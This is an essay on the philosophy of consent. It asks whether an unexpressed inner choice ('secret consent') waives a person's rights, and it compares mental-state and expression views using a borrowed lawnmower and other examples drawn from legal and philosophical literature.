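# Consent as a State of Mind and the Problem of Secret Consent

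## What consent does, and the case of the person who is willing but silent

A person who consents permits someone else to do something that would otherwise violate her rights. "Consent turns a trespass into a dinner party; a battery into a handshake," as the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) put it in *The Moral Magic of Consent*. Philosophers and lawyers mostly agree about this effect, but they disagree about what a person has to do to consent, and in particular about whether she has to do anything that someone else could see or hear.

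Suppose a woman sees that her neighbour's lawnmower has broken down halfway across his lawn. She decides he can use hers but forgets to tell him. Unaware of her decision, he takes the mower from her open shed without asking, cuts his grass and returns it clean. One view is that he wronged her, because he took her property with no idea whether she minded. The other is that he did not, because she had already decided he could use it.

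The owner actually chose to let this man use this mower before he touched it. Her choice therefore differs from hypothetical consent, which is the consent she would have given if he had asked, and from forgiving him afterwards. The stakes are deliberately low. Much of the literature argues from sex and surgery, but Renée Jorgensen Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, points out that people also consent when they swap seats on a flight or buy a coffee, and holds that a good account of consent should work for these dealings too.

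### Rights, duties and what consent removes

The owner's right over her mower has several parts, which the American legal theorist Wesley Hohfeld (1879–1918) separated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rights* gives his definitions. A person has a *claim* that someone else do or refrain from something if and only if that other person owes her a duty to do so. The owner has a claim against everyone else that they leave her mower alone, so each of them owes her a duty to do so, and anyone who breaks that duty wrongs her in particular. A person has a *privilege* to do something if and only if he has no duty not to do it. The owner has a privilege to use her mower, but at the start of the morning the neighbour does not.

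Hohfeld also identified *powers*, which are abilities to change who has which claims, duties and privileges. In the encyclopedia's example, the owner of a computer can waive her claim by letting someone use the machine, give the claim up altogether by abandoning the machine, or transfer the claim by making the machine someone else's property. To consent is to waive a claim. When the mower's owner consents, the neighbour loses his duty to leave it alone and gains a privilege to use it. Promising is also a power, but as Jessica Keiser (2022) notes in *The Case for Consent Pluralism*, a promise puts an obligation on the person who makes it, while consent gives a permission to the person who receives it.

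The change is narrow. *Permissive Consent* (Neil Manson, 2016) gives the example of a woman who lets one person take her vintage motorbike. Anyone else who takes it still wrongs her, and so does the first person if he takes her prize cutlery instead. Likewise, permission for the neighbour to use the mower doesn't cover his brother or the hedge trimmer. But the change can also matter to bystanders. Bolinger observes that if someone takes a mug without its owner's consent, other people have some reason to help her get it back, and that they have no such reason if she consented.

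On a weaker conception, consent only stops the person who gave it from complaining later, and the act itself may remain a serious wrong. Two of the eight accounts that Hurd distinguishes in *The Normative Force of Consent* are of this kind. On the other six, consent eliminates an obligation, so the act no longer wrongs the person who gave it. The dispute over silent willingness is among people who accept this second idea but disagree about what eliminates the obligation.

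Even on that stronger idea, consent settles only a matter between two people, not whether the act is right all things considered. Massimo Renzo (2022), in *Defective Normative Powers*, imagines borrowing a friend's car to reach the airport. The friend agrees, so taking the car doesn't violate his rights, but it may still be wrong if the trip is unimportant and the friend's family will be stranded for days. Or suppose the man with the broken mower has promised a night-shift nurse on the other side of his house to keep quiet until noon. If he starts mowing at nine, he wrongs the nurse, even with the owner's full consent.

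An act can also be justified without consent. In Keiser's example, someone takes a car without the owner's consent to drive a sick child to hospital. The driver is justified, although he may still have wronged the owner. The emergency outweighs his duty to leave the car alone, whereas consent would have removed that duty, which is why the philosopher Richard Healey describes consent as a "cancelling permission". In the mower case, there is only long grass and no emergency to outweigh the duty, so the borrowing is consistent with the owner's rights only if she allowed it.

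Some apparent consent gives no permission. Consent that does give permission is called *valid*, and writers on medical ethics usually set three conditions for it, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains. The person must be competent to decide, which a patient still confused from an anaesthetic is not. She must be informed enough about what she is allowing. In another of Manson's examples, a woman who offers her hand to be kissed permits nothing if the man is impersonating her lover. She must also act voluntarily, which she does not if the man has threatened to kill her unless she holds out her hand. How much information is enough is a hard question, which the legal theorist Larry Alexander (2014) calls "undertheorized" in *The Ontology of Consent*, but it is separate from the question about silence. Anni Räty (2024) accordingly assumes in *The Value of Uptake*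 that all the conditions hold, and the same assumption applies below unless otherwise stated.

### Wronging someone and being to blame

Most people will find some fault with the neighbour for taking the mower without any reason to think he was allowed to. This fault does not prove that he wronged the owner. Kimberly Ferzan (2016) shows why in *Consent, Culpability, and the Law of Rape*, using two examples from criminal law.

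In the first case, a driver who is sober, attentive and within the speed limit accidentally runs someone over. He has still done something wrongful, because the person he hit had a right not to be hit. But he is not culpable, and he has committed no crime unless the law imposes strict liability (liability without fault). In the second case, a man who intends to kill shoots someone who turns out to be already dead. He has not committed the wrong of killing a person, but he is culpable, and a court may convict him of attempted murder.

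*Wronging* someone means violating one of her rights, whatever the person acting believed. *Culpability* is blameworthiness, and it depends on what he believed or should have believed, so he can be culpable through carelessness. Ferzan uses Hurd's definition, under which a person is culpable if he intends a wrongful act, knows he will do one, or fails to infer from the available evidence that he will.

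The word "permissible" is confusing here because people use it for both ideas. Ferzan calls an act permissible if it is not wrongful. She reads Alan Wertheimer, who wrote a well-known book on consent to sexual relations, as holding that an act is not permissible if the actor is to blame for it. Two people could agree about everything that happened at the shed and still seem to disagree, because one of them calls the borrowing permissible, meaning only that it violated no right.

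So the neighbour's fault doesn't settle whether the owner's private decision had already removed his duty. If it had, he is like the man who shoots a corpse. On the evidence he had, he was ready to violate a right, but by luck there was no right to violate. If it had not, he violated the owner's right and is a trespasser.

### Two views and four cases

On the *mental-state view*, consent is an inner choice or attitude, and it is complete as soon as the person has made that choice or formed that attitude. Words, nods and signatures are evidence of consent, not part of it, though someone who acts without such evidence can be blameworthy. Hurd, Alexander and Ferzan each defend a version of this view, but they disagree about which state of mind counts as consent. On this view, a person gives *secret consent* when she makes the inner choice but has not made it known to the person who acts. The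 owner of the mower, who is willing but silent, has given secret consent.

On an *expression view*, she had not consented, because consent needs outward behaviour, such as saying yes, nodding or handing over the key to the shed. Some who hold this view think the behaviour is enough by itself, and others also require an inner choice. Either way, the owner intended to be generous to her neighbour but had not yet given him permission.

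(The literature has many names for these positions. "Attitudinal", "subjective" and "mentalist" all refer to the mental-state view. Tom Dougherty (2019), in *Consent, Communication, and Abandonment*, calls its rival the "Behavioral View", and other writers call the version that needs only behaviour "performative" and the version that needs both elements "hybrid".)

As Manson points out, the mental-state view implies that the inner choice and the behaviour can each occur without the other, so there are four possible cases. The table shows whether, on each view, the neighbour wrongs the owner by taking the mower in each case.

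| The owner | Mental-state view | Expression view, behaviour and choice both needed | Expression view, behaviour enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| has decided he may, and tells him so | No | No | No |
| has not decided he may, and says nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| has decided he may, and says nothing (the silent yes) | No | Yes | Yes |
| has not decided he may, but tells him he may (the insincere yes) | Yes | Yes | No |

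The first two rows are ordinary lending and ordinary taking, and nobody disputes them. Nearly all everyday cases are of these two kinds, which helps explain how people can go years without noticing that they hold either view.

The mental-state view conflicts with every expression view over the silent yes. Expression views can also differ over how much the owner would have needed to do. Räty contrasts a view on which the consenter must successfully communicate her permission with one on which she need only deliberately do something that indicates it, even if nobody notices. If the owner had sent her neighbour a text message that never reached his phone, he would have permission on the second view but not on the first.

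The views divide differently over an insincere yes. Manson describes a woman who owns a vintage motorcycle that she believes does not run. Her boss asks to take it for a ride. She would refuse if she thought it worked, but she wants to please her boss, so she says yes and plans to look surprised when the engine fails to start. The engine starts, and the boss rides off. On the mental-state view, the boss had no consent and wronged the owner, though blamelessly, because the boss had every reason to believe the yes. If behaviour is enough, the boss had permission. Those who require both the mental state and the behaviour agree with the mental-state view here, because the owner never chose to allow the ride.

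The two kinds of expression view are closer than the table suggests. Bolinger notes that the distinction between them depends on what the inner element is. Many accounts that treat consent as a kind of speech act require the speaker to intend her listener to recognise that she is giving permission. The motorcycle's owner intended her boss to think she was giving permission, but she had not decided to let the ride happen. A view that requires only the intention belongs in the last column, and one that requires the decision belongs in the column before it.

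A person can go further than silence and say no aloud while inwardly allowing the act. In another of Manson's cases, a woman has decided to let a suitor kiss her hand, but she refuses him aloud because a richer suitor is watching. The first suitor kisses her hand anyway. Manson thinks he surely wrongs her and isn't merely blameworthy. But the mental-state view implies that he violates none of her rights, however badly he behaves.

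A reader's intuition about the mower, however firm, may not be worth much as evidence. Dougherty observes that philosophers have reported opposite intuitions about cases with the same structure, and sometimes about the same case. In Renzo's example, a parent watches on a security camera as an estranged son is about to take money from the parent's car. The parent cannot call out to him, does not want him to become a thief, and so silently waives the claim to the money. Renzo thinks that the son avoids the particular wrong of taking the money without consent, though he still wrongs the parent by his disrespect in not asking. But Renzo grants that others may see this as a case of forgiveness. Bolinger is more sceptical. She finds intuitions about such cases "murky at best", and suspects that they often follow from the theory a person already holds.

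## Which state of mind counts as consent

Defenders of the mental-state view agree that the mower's owner consented when she decided that her neighbour could use it, but they disagree about what that decision was. She may have intended him to take the mower, given up her objection to his taking it, or simply decided that it was okay with her. All three descriptions fit her, so it hardly matters in her case which is right. It matters when a person permits something she hopes won't happen, puts up with something she can't prevent, or has never thought about the matter.

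### Intending another person's act

Hurd models consent on criminal law. Most crimes consist of an outward act and a state of mind, and on her account consent needs only the state of mind. The content of that state of mind depends on the crime. If the crime requires the defendant to know that he is doing something, the person who consents must have his doing it as her purpose. For example, if a man commits criminal trespass only when he knows that he is entering someone's land, the landowner consents to his entry only if her purpose is that he enter. So to consent is to intend what the other person does. Hurd calls this "prima facie" consent because it may still be invalid.

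Alexander (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent (II)*, agrees that consent is a state of mind but thinks Hurd has picked the wrong one. He doubts that one person can intend another's act. People seem able to intend only what is up to them, which is one reason to share his doubt. The owner can intend to leave the shed open, but the neighbour decides whether to take the mower. In ordinary speech, though, a father may well say that he intends his daughter to learn the piano.

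Alexander also objects that even if people could intend what others do, they usually don't intend it when they consent, because they are often "relieved, not frustrated" when the other person leaves the permission unused. The owner might be delighted to hear that her neighbour has hired a gardener instead.

Relief may be weaker evidence than Alexander supposes, because a man who intends to see his dentist on Friday may also be delighted when the dentist cancels. But he had taken steps to get there, such as arranging to leave work early, and he will probably book another appointment. The owner of the mower, by contrast, has no reason to remind her neighbour about the mower or check that it has petrol, and if he never comes, she has not failed at anything. This difference suggests that she permitted the borrowing without intending it. Hurd could reply that she had a conditional intention that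 he take the mower if he wanted it. But intending to leave the choice to him is very close to what Alexander thinks consent is.

### Giving up an objection, or deciding that it is okay

On Alexander's account, the person who consents intends only to forgo her moral objection to the act. His later paper defines consent as the mental state of "waiving one's moral or legal objection". Hurd takes the owner's state of mind to be about what the neighbour will do, whereas Alexander's *waiver of objection* is about whether she will hold it against him. Alexander concludes that nobody can describe consent without using moral notions, and that consent could not exist without them, so a creature with no idea of right and wrong might want and choose things but could not consent.

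Two other defenders of the mental-state view think that this asks too much of people. Ferzan points out that someone who lets another person do something rarely has rights and duties in mind. She just thinks, "this is okay with me." The legal scholar Kenneth Simons, in *Actual, apparent and hypothetical consent in tort law*, gives the example of a man who plays football or wrestles under a misapprehension. He believes that he can sue anyone who injures him in the normal course of play unless he has signed a written release. So he has no intention of waiving his right to sue, and yet Simons thinks a court would properly conclude that he had consented to the contact. (English and Canadian law apparently take the other line on a related question. A passenger who accepts a lift from a drunk driver keeps his right to sue unless he believes that he is giving it up. Simons thinks this is a mistake,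 because ordinary people often don't understand the legal implications of what they do.)

The example works against anyone who thinks that consent requires an intention to give up a *legal* right, but it is less clear that it works against Alexander. The player is wrong about the law, but he presumably doesn't think that an opponent who tackles him fairly is mistreating him, so he may have waived his moral objection. A person can drop a complaint without Hohfeld's vocabulary, and arguably does so by thinking "fine, go ahead." Ferzan herself treats the gap as small. She calls this her only worry about Alexander's formulation and leaves the "semantic details" for later.

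Ferzan's own view is that consent is *willed acquiescence*, an inner choice to allow the act. She objects to the familiar question of whether consent is something a person does or feels, because it overlooks mental acts such as adding two and two, picking a flavour of ice cream, or deciding how long to keep reading an article. Choosing to let a neighbour cross the lawn is also a mental act. Such a choice doesn't require enthusiasm, so Ferzan distinguishes consent, which only allows the act, from a request, which communicates a positive desire for it.

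Willed acquiescence also requires more than doing nothing. Ferzan describes a man who wakes to find someone performing a sexual act on him. He doesn't want it but is too panicked to speak or move. He has not chosen to allow anything, so the other person wrongs him. An observer could not tell him apart from a man who lay still because he had decided he didn't mind.

According to Ferzan, Alexander worries that "acquiescence" may be too weak a notion, because a person can acquiesce in something she objects to but knows she cannot stop. Ferzan grants that he has a point.

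### Westen's factual consent

The legal scholar Peter Westen uses a notion of consent that explicitly includes this kind of acquiescence. In *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases* (2004), he says that a person "factually" consents to an act when she chooses it in any of three ways. She may want it unconditionally, prefer it under the circumstances she believes she is in, or care so little that she is willing to let others decide whether it happens. The owner of the mower, for example, might be pleased that the machine is getting some use, might prefer lending it to looking at a half-cut lawn, or might not care either way.

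A woman who hands her purse to an armed robber also consents in this sense, since she prefers losing the purse to being shot. Westen accepts such results, but he doesn't think the robber has permission. Factual consent need not be valid, and hers is not, because a woman with a gun pointed at her is not free enough. Some statutes use the word "consent" for the bare choice and others only for a valid one. Westen suspects that this ambiguity explains why a Texas grand jury at first refused to indict an armed intruder for rape in 1992. The woman he attacked had agreed to submit if he wore a condom, and jurors may have mistaken this forced choice for the kind of consent that makes sex lawful.

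Westen does not straightforwardly defend the thesis that Hurd, Alexander and Ferzan hold. In *The Logic of Consent*, he mainly classifies the legal uses of the word "consent", sorting them into contrasting pairs, one of which is attitude and expression. In the 2004 article, he denies that either one is the uniquely correct definition for rape law and calls the choice between them a matter of policy. When Manson lists philosophers who think that a mental act is enough to give permission, in *Permissive consent*, he includes Hurd and Alexander but not Westen. Westen later came closer to them. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (2016), Alexander, Hurd and Westen describe themselves as people who believe that consent is "just the attitude".

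In *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, an earlier review of Westen's book, Hurd (2005) objects to calling submission under threat any kind of consent. She would reserve the word for choices that change what someone else may do, and submission under threat leaves the aggressor's duties unchanged. Westen uses the word more widely to distinguish a victim who fights until an attacker overpowers her from one who submits to save her life. Hurd answers that this difference now has no moral importance. She also concedes that the disagreement may be largely semantic, because she would call the same state of mind "acquiescence". Ferzan and Westen (2017), in *How to Think (Like a Lawyer) About Rape*, recommend asking first whether the person was willing, which they call *assent*, and only then whether her assent was valid.

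### Four cases

Four people show where the definitions agree and where they don't.

- **The host** invites a man to dinner out of a sense of obligation and hopes that he will decline. He comes, and is as boring as she feared. (The case is one of Simons's, who refers to Alexander for it.)
- **The patient** dreads an operation but chooses it, because without it she will lose her leg.
- **The resigned owner** has a neighbour who takes her mower every Saturday whatever she says. She still minds, but she has stopped protesting because it does no good.
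- **The unaware owner** doesn't know that her neighbour's mower has broken down and has never thought about lending hers. If he asked, she would say yes.

The table applies each definition to them.

| | Intending the act | Waiver of objection | Willed acquiescence | Factual consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The host | Doubtful | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The patient | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The resigned owner | No | No | No, if "okay with me" excludes mere resignation | Only if she prefers it to the alternatives |
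| The unaware owner | No | No | No | Probably not |

Nobody thinks the boring guest is a trespasser, so a definition of consent has to count the host as consenting. Hurd's 1996 definition has trouble doing so. The host doesn't want the man to come, and she doesn't need him to come as a means to anything, since the invitation alone discharges her obligation. Hurd's wording in the 2005 review is easier to apply. There she writes of a person choosing another's conduct for herself, and the host may well choose his company over the rudeness of turning him away at the door. Westen can also include the host, because under the circumstances she prefers letting him in. Alexander and Ferzan can include her without difficulty, because she has decided to let him come and won't hold it against him.

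The host also shows that a person can sincerely permit something while being insincere about wanting it. Ferzan defines an invitation as a request, and the host's request expresses a desire she doesn't have, but her permission is real. Simons similarly contrasts welcoming a passionate kiss from a partner with tolerating a long, unpleasant kiss on the cheek from an oblivious aunt. The two feel very different, but a person may be willing to permit either.

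All four definitions include the reluctant patient. Hurd had already distinguished choice from desire, in a passage that Westen quotes, and the patient clearly chooses what she would much rather avoid. She even satisfies the demanding test that the host fails, because she intends that someone operate. If her surgeon fell ill, she would look for another. Both she and the woman with the purse are choosing the lesser evil, but only the patient's consent counts, because nobody is threatening her to make her agree. In Simons's view, reluctant consent can be effective as long as the reluctance doesn't come from illegitimate coercion or pressure.

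The resigned owner is the person Alexander had in mind when he called acquiescence too weak. She hasn't consented, because she still objects to what her neighbour does, and Alexander's definition explicitly mentions objecting. Her lack of power to stop him isn't the reason. Another owner, just as powerless, could think the matter over and decide that he is welcome to the mower, and she would then be permitting what he does. Hurd quotes with approval Westen's remark that it is a fallacy to assume that people never welcome what they cannot prevent. Ferzan's definition also distinguishes the two owners, provided that "this is okay with me" means more than "there is nothing I can do about it".

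The resigned owner is harder to account for on Westen's definition. If she merely expects to lose the mower each Saturday, she has chosen nothing. If she would rather her neighbour took it than broke the lock on the shed, she factually consents, and Westen has to appeal to her lack of freedom to explain why the neighbour still has no permission. Alexander can explain this without appealing to freedom, because she has not dropped her objection.

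### The person who has never thought about it

The unaware owner matters more than the others because her situation is so common. An owner has made decisions about almost none of the things that other people might do with her property, though she would give an answer if they asked.

The difference between deciding to allow something and being disposed to allow it is easy to overlook because the English word "willing" covers both. "She is willing to lend her tools" can mean that she decided this morning to lend them. It can also mean that she has a *standing willingness*, a disposition to agree if asked, which she has even when she is asleep. The unaware owner has this disposition. She has no objection to the neighbour's using the mower, but she hasn't waived one, because she hasn't decided that the borrowing is okay with her.

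Westen's account seems to exclude her, though she might fit his category of indifference if she is described as someone who would leave the matter to others. He writes of people choosing an act, and Hurd reports that he also requires the person to appreciate what kind of act it is. The philosopher Kent Hurtig, in *Consent and Normativity*, quotes another of Westen's descriptions, "a felt willingness", and it is hard to feel willing about a borrowing one has never thought about.

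Simons defines consent as "willingness", which could be read either way, and he explains why the dispositional reading would be a mistake. On that reading, a person consents if she would have welcomed the act, or would not have objected to it, had someone asked her. She would then be consenting in a vast range of circumstances, including while asleep or unconscious. A good-natured man asleep on a train would already have consented to his friend borrowing his coat, the next passenger reading his newspaper, and countless other things he knows nothing about. Simons says that such a loose standard would embody "an unduly weak conception of autonomy". He much prefers to treat consent as a mental action, such as a decision to permit the conduct, rather than "a mere fleeting attitude of acquiescence".

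The dispositional reading, on which standing willingness is enough for consent, would also remove most of the difference between consent and hypothetical consent. A neighbour who correctly guessed that the owner would say yes would already have her permission, and asking her would only be a way of checking. But if consent is a mental act, he can guess correctly and still lack permission, because she has not yet used her power to give it.

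However, one difficulty with treating consent as a mental act is that much everyday permission doesn't seem to involve any decision the person could recall or date. A woman goes on talking while her friend eats chips from her plate. She sees his hand and perhaps moves the plate nearer, but she never thinks "this is okay with me". *Do you read me*, a paper on the legal notion of consent, describes a consenting state of mind as "going along with" a plan of action, and allows that the person may not even reflect on it. This state falls somewhere between a decision and a disposition. Unlike the man asleep on the train, the woman is aware of what her friend is doing and adjusts to it.

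A defender of the mental-act account can say that she did decide, as a driver decides to slow down for a bend without putting it into words. That is plausible in the case of the chips. But the less a decision requires, the harder it is to distinguish someone who has decided from someone who has merely failed to object, like Ferzan's panicked man.

An owner who has never thought about a particular use of her property may still have made a choice that covers it. Suppose she decided last spring that anyone on her street may use whatever is in the shed. Her decision covers this neighbour's lawn and this particular Saturday, even though she has not thought about either. Much ordinary permission comes from general decisions like this, so the mental-act account can explain it without appealing to dispositions.

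### What the choice covers, and from when

If an inner choice gives permission, its content ought to determine who is permitted to do what. In *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*, the philosopher Elise Woodard sets out the principle that goes with this mental-state view. Conflicting intentions aside, an act falls within a person's consent if and only if she intends to release the other person from his duty not to do it. The argument is that control over *whether* one consents would be worth little without control over *what* one consents to. Woodard imagines letting a friend stay in her summer house while she is away. On this principle, whether he may bring his dog depends on whether she intends to release him from his duty not to bring it.

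This wording suits Alexander's account best, since it mentions releasing someone from a duty. Hurd would look at the person's purpose, but the result is usually the same. Suppose the mower's owner sees a stranger in a familiar coat wheeling it away, takes him for her neighbour, and is content to let him have it. The stranger has no permission, because she chose to let her neighbour have it. Hurd reaches the same conclusion about a woman who agrees to sex with a man she mistakes for another. She has not consented to sex with this man, though he may not be liable if he reasonably believed that she had.

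Dougherty's objection to the principle concerns smaller mistakes. In Woodard's illustration, the owner of the summer house says "Please, bring your dog!" believing that the dog is a golden retriever, when it is a Labrador. It would be absurd to say that the friend may not bring it. A defender of the principle can fairly reply to this example that the owner intended to allow "your dog", and that her mistake about its breed no more limits her permission than a mistake about its name would.

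In a more awkward version, she privately intended that the friend not bring a Labrador. The principle implies that he has no permission to bring one, while Dougherty thinks that the public meaning of her words prevails over her private intention. Woodard suggests that defenders could accept this implication and explain away its oddity by saying that the friend acts without consent but is blameless, and that people may be mistaking his blamelessness for permission. Woodard adds that she doesn't always have clear intuitions about such cases, which limits how much the cases can prove for either side.

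The timing of consent follows from the same idea. Hurtig imagines two people who can communicate only by post. One writes to ask whether he may come to stay. The other reads the letter on Monday and posts a reply that evening saying he is welcome, which arrives on Wednesday. Hurtig thinks it obvious that she consented on Monday and that her guest found out on Wednesday. The example counts against any view on which consent has to reach the other person, but not against an expression view that requires only some deliberate outward sign, since writing and posting the reply on Monday would be such a sign. The mental-state view puts her consent slightly earlier, when she made up her mind.

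Consent given partway through an act covers only the rest of it. Ferzan says that when someone chooses to allow an act already under way, the person doing it does not wrong them from that point on. If the neighbour is halfway across the lawn when its owner looks up and decides that she doesn't mind, her consent covers his remaining steps but not the ones he has already taken. The same rule applies to more serious acts.

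Permission also has to continue after the thought that created it ends. A patient who chooses an operation on Monday is unconscious when the surgeon begins on Tuesday. If her consent were a feeling, or a conscious thought that had to be present throughout, it would end when the anaesthetic took effect. If consent is an act, she performed it when she chose the operation, and the permission she gave can remain in force until she revokes it. The surgeon may therefore operate while she is unconscious. A patient who never made this choice has not consented, even if she would certainly have agreed.

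## The case for consent as an inner choice

On the mental-state view, a patient who decides to have an operation has already permitted it, even if she has told nobody. Defenders of the view have four main arguments. To succeed, an argument has to show that an inner choice is *enough* for consent. Many people who hold an expression view agree that consent requires an inner choice, so showing only that would not settle the dispute.

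### Control over one's own boundaries

Ferzan imagines seeing her neighbour walk across her lawn to get to the street. She thinks "that is okay with me" and never mentions it to him. In her view he does not wrong her. The argument behind this verdict has two premises and a conclusion:

1. People have the power to consent because it gives them control over who may cross their boundaries.
2. A person has the most control if she can allow a crossing simply by choosing to.
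3. So choosing is enough for consent.

The first premise is hard to deny. In *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding*, Healey (2022) quotes the philosopher Seana Shiffrin on an imaginary person who has complete sovereignty over her body and home but cannot let anyone else in. Shiffrin thinks such sovereignty is too impoverished to count as autonomy. A right to keep out surgeons, friends and hairdressers is worth much less to someone who can never let them in.

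The conclusion follows only if a power works in whatever way best serves the purpose for which people have it. Renzo defends this assumption and gives the best support for the second premise. If the other person had to receive and understand the message, the consenter's power would depend on luck. Her email lending a friend a bike might be caught by a spam filter, or the friend might not be listening when she offers it. She can make the decision itself whether or not the message gets through.

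This is a good objection to views that require successful communication, but other expression views ask only that the person try to communicate. Sending an email is almost as much up to her as making the decision, even if a spam filter blocks it. So for anyone who can send a message or leave a note, the mental-state view adds very little control. Renzo recognises this, so his main example is a parent who watches a son on a security camera but cannot reach him. If consent requires an attempt to communicate, the son can make his parent the victim of a theft whatever the parent would prefer, whereas the parent can prevent that particular wrong if consent requires only a choice.

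Ferzan adds that inner choice predicts whether people feel wronged better than outward behaviour does, and cites two criminal cases in which choice and behaviour did not match. But feelings are only rough evidence of whether someone has been wronged. A stranger who uses an owner's mower while she is on holiday wrongs her, even if she never finds out and so never feels wronged.

Healey replies that control is not the only thing that makes consent valuable. In his example, Carla wants to borrow a book that Dan treasures because his mother gave it to him. Locks and alarms could give Dan control over whether Carla takes the book, and a private act of will could give him control over whether she wrongs him by taking it. He could have both kinds of control even if Carla thought his permission irrelevant, but it would still matter to their friendship that she asked. Healey concludes that consent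 also serves an interest in *shared understanding*, which Dan and Carla have when she treats his decision as settling whether she may take the book and they both know that she does.

This leads Healey to propose a publicity condition, under which an act counts as giving someone consent only if both people can observe it and both know that they can. A private thought fails this condition, unlike a nod across the table. He compares consent to a traffic light that one person controls and both can see.

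A defender of the mental-state view can answer that Dan is free to speak whenever he wants a shared understanding with Carla. If he has privately decided that she may have the book and she takes it without asking, he can complain that she was inconsiderate, but not that she violated his rights. Ferzan makes a similar distinction. She grants that going ahead without asking is disrespectful. But people can be disrespectful in countless ways, and she thinks anyone who treats disrespect as the central wrong has to say which ways count.

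Healey responds that if Carla can avoid the disrespect only by letting Dan's consent guide her, then their interest in avoiding it should help determine what consent is. This seems right, but an interest can help determine what consent is without making expression a requirement. Healey himself says that nobody can simply infer the rules of consent from the interests behind it, and he leaves a full defence of the publicity condition for another paper. His claim is also chiefly about friends and sexual partners, and he allows that it may fit arm's-length business dealings less well.

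Treating a private choice as the fullest form of control also raises a more practical difficulty. The owner of the mower wants her neighbour to be able to cut his grass. If he is scrupulous, he will leave the mower alone until he hears from her, so her silent decision achieves nothing. She has to give him something he can rely on. Renzo agrees that consent serves the recipient as well as the giver, since the recipient needs a fair chance to avoid doing wrong. He thinks the mental-state view can provide this if it suitably limits the power of consent, for example by not letting people withdraw consent from something that has already happened.

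The autonomy argument therefore succeeds against the requirement that consent reach the other person, but it is much weaker against a requirement that people at least try to express their consent when they easily can.

### The offered hand

The second argument starts from cases in which a person behaves exactly as if she were consenting but gives no permission. In *Permissive consent*, a woman nods and holds out her hand to be kissed. She gives permission if the man has simply asked, but not if he has threatened to kill her or is posing as her lover.

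Her behaviour is the same each time, so it can't explain the difference. The obvious alternative is her state of mind. When the man is an impostor, for instance, she has decided to let her lover kiss her hand but has made no decision about this man. A defender of the mental-state view may argue that behaviour without the right state of mind gives no permission, so the permission must come from the state of mind.

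But it doesn't follow that consent is only a mental state. A wedding at gunpoint doesn't make a valid marriage, because the bride or groom has not freely chosen it, but two people who have each silently decided to marry aren't married yet either. Consent may likewise require both a choice and an outward act. Manson rejects the mental-state view and uses the examples only to support the claim that consent needs some mental act.

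The threat case may not establish even that. The woman may well decide to let the man kiss her hand, because she would rather do that than die. Hurd's 1996 theory allows for this, since prima facie consent has no moral force if it results from duress. So she may make both the choice and the gesture, but not freely. Someone who thinks behaviour is sufficient can explain the case in much the same way, by saying that a nod gives permission unless a threat or deception produced it.

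A better test would leave out the threats and deceptions. Suppose a man is dozing in a deckchair when his neighbour asks to borrow his mower. The man's head drops forward in what looks like a nod. He hasn't given permission, although nobody has threatened or misled him. So behaviour must at least be deliberate to count as consent. Whether the man must also have decided to lend the mower depends on whether people consent when they deliberately say yes without meaning it.

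Manson has other reasons for thinking that consent requires a mental act. The power to consent is discretionary. A person may use it generously, selfishly or on a whim, so using it involves a decision. A person can also consent to actions that nobody ever performs. Intentions can likewise be about things that never happen, and it is natural to suppose that consent gets this feature from the mind.

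To show that an inner choice is enough for consent, and not just necessary, a defender has to add that behaviour only provides evidence of that choice. Manson states this step fairly before arguing against it. A patient who wants surgery should tell her surgeon, because the surgeon will not operate without reason to believe she agrees. On the mental-state view, this is a practical reason to speak, but her decision to forgo her objection makes the operation permissible.

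*Do you read me* also treats communication as evidence of an underlying state of mind, and says that most consensual acts take place without it. If so, it would be odd to make communication part of what consent is. But the paper distinguishes intentionally communicating consent from behaving in a way that reveals it. A woman who moves her plate closer to a friend who is eating her chips may not intend to tell him anything, but her consent is hardly secret. Most uncommunicated consent is probably like hers. Because such cases are common, they count against requiring people to announce their consent, but they don't support the idea that consent can exist with no outward sign.

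The second argument still shows that anyone who holds an expression view has to explain what the behaviour contributes besides information. One answer is Healey's shared understanding, and another is Manson's claim that consent has to be addressed to someone.

### The person who cannot communicate

Hurd imagines a severely disabled person who cannot communicate by any means, and holds that she can still give consent even though nobody will ever know. *Consent and Normativity* gives a medical version. A patient's mind is in full working order, but she is paralysed and cannot speak. She consents to an operation and has no way of telling the surgeon. In steps, the argument is as follows:

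1. The patient understands the operation and decides to allow it.
2. Paralysis does not take away a person's authority over her own body.
3. If consent needed outward behaviour, paralysis would take that authority away.
4. So consent does not need outward behaviour.

The example has to be extreme because someone who can still move an eyelid can arrange for a blink to mean yes, and an expression view can count that blink as consent. Hurtig also mentions a research volunteer whose completed consent form goes missing before the researcher sees it. But filling in a form is outward behaviour, so the volunteer is a counterexample only to views that require successful communication, and not to Manson's theory, which counts an unread note as consent.

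Manson raises the obvious objection, on behalf of critics, that it would surely be wrong for anyone to attempt sexual contact with the person Hurd describes, whatever she had privately accepted. Defenders of the mental-state view agree that anyone who did so without evidence of her consent would be to blame, and deny only that he would also have violated her right. Manson accepts that the objection is therefore not conclusive.

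The third premise is easier to attack. A person can have authority over something without having the means to exercise it. If snow keeps a voter from the polling station, she still has the right to vote, but her silent preference for a candidate isn't a vote. Similarly, the paralysed patient still has the right not to be operated on without her consent, and nobody else has acquired the power to consent for her, but she has no means of giving consent. On this reply, her situation is a misfortune but not a problem for a theory that requires consent to be expressed.

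But the comparison with voting is not perfect. A vote is meant to be counted, so a vote that nobody could ever count would be pointless. Renzo gives a reason to think that a permission nobody could ever learn of can still have a point. People care about what others do to them and also about whether others wrong them in doing it. The paralysed patient can't affect whether the surgeon operates, but if her choice is enough for consent, she can at least determine whether he violates her right by operating.

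Suppose the surgeon operates on two such patients to save their lives. One has silently decided to allow the operation and the other to refuse it. The surgeon cannot know what either has decided and does his best for both. He still seems to do something to the second patient that he does not do to the first. The mental-state view explains this difference because, on that view, only the first patient has consented, while on an expression view neither has.

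An expression view can still treat the two patients differently. Dougherty argues that a sexual act without expressed consent is much worse when it is also against the person's will. Someone could extend this to the patients and say that the surgeon's treatment of the second is far more serious. But the view still implies that the surgeon would be infringing the first patient's right, even if the emergency justified it, while she lay there agreeing to everything he did, and that is hard to believe.

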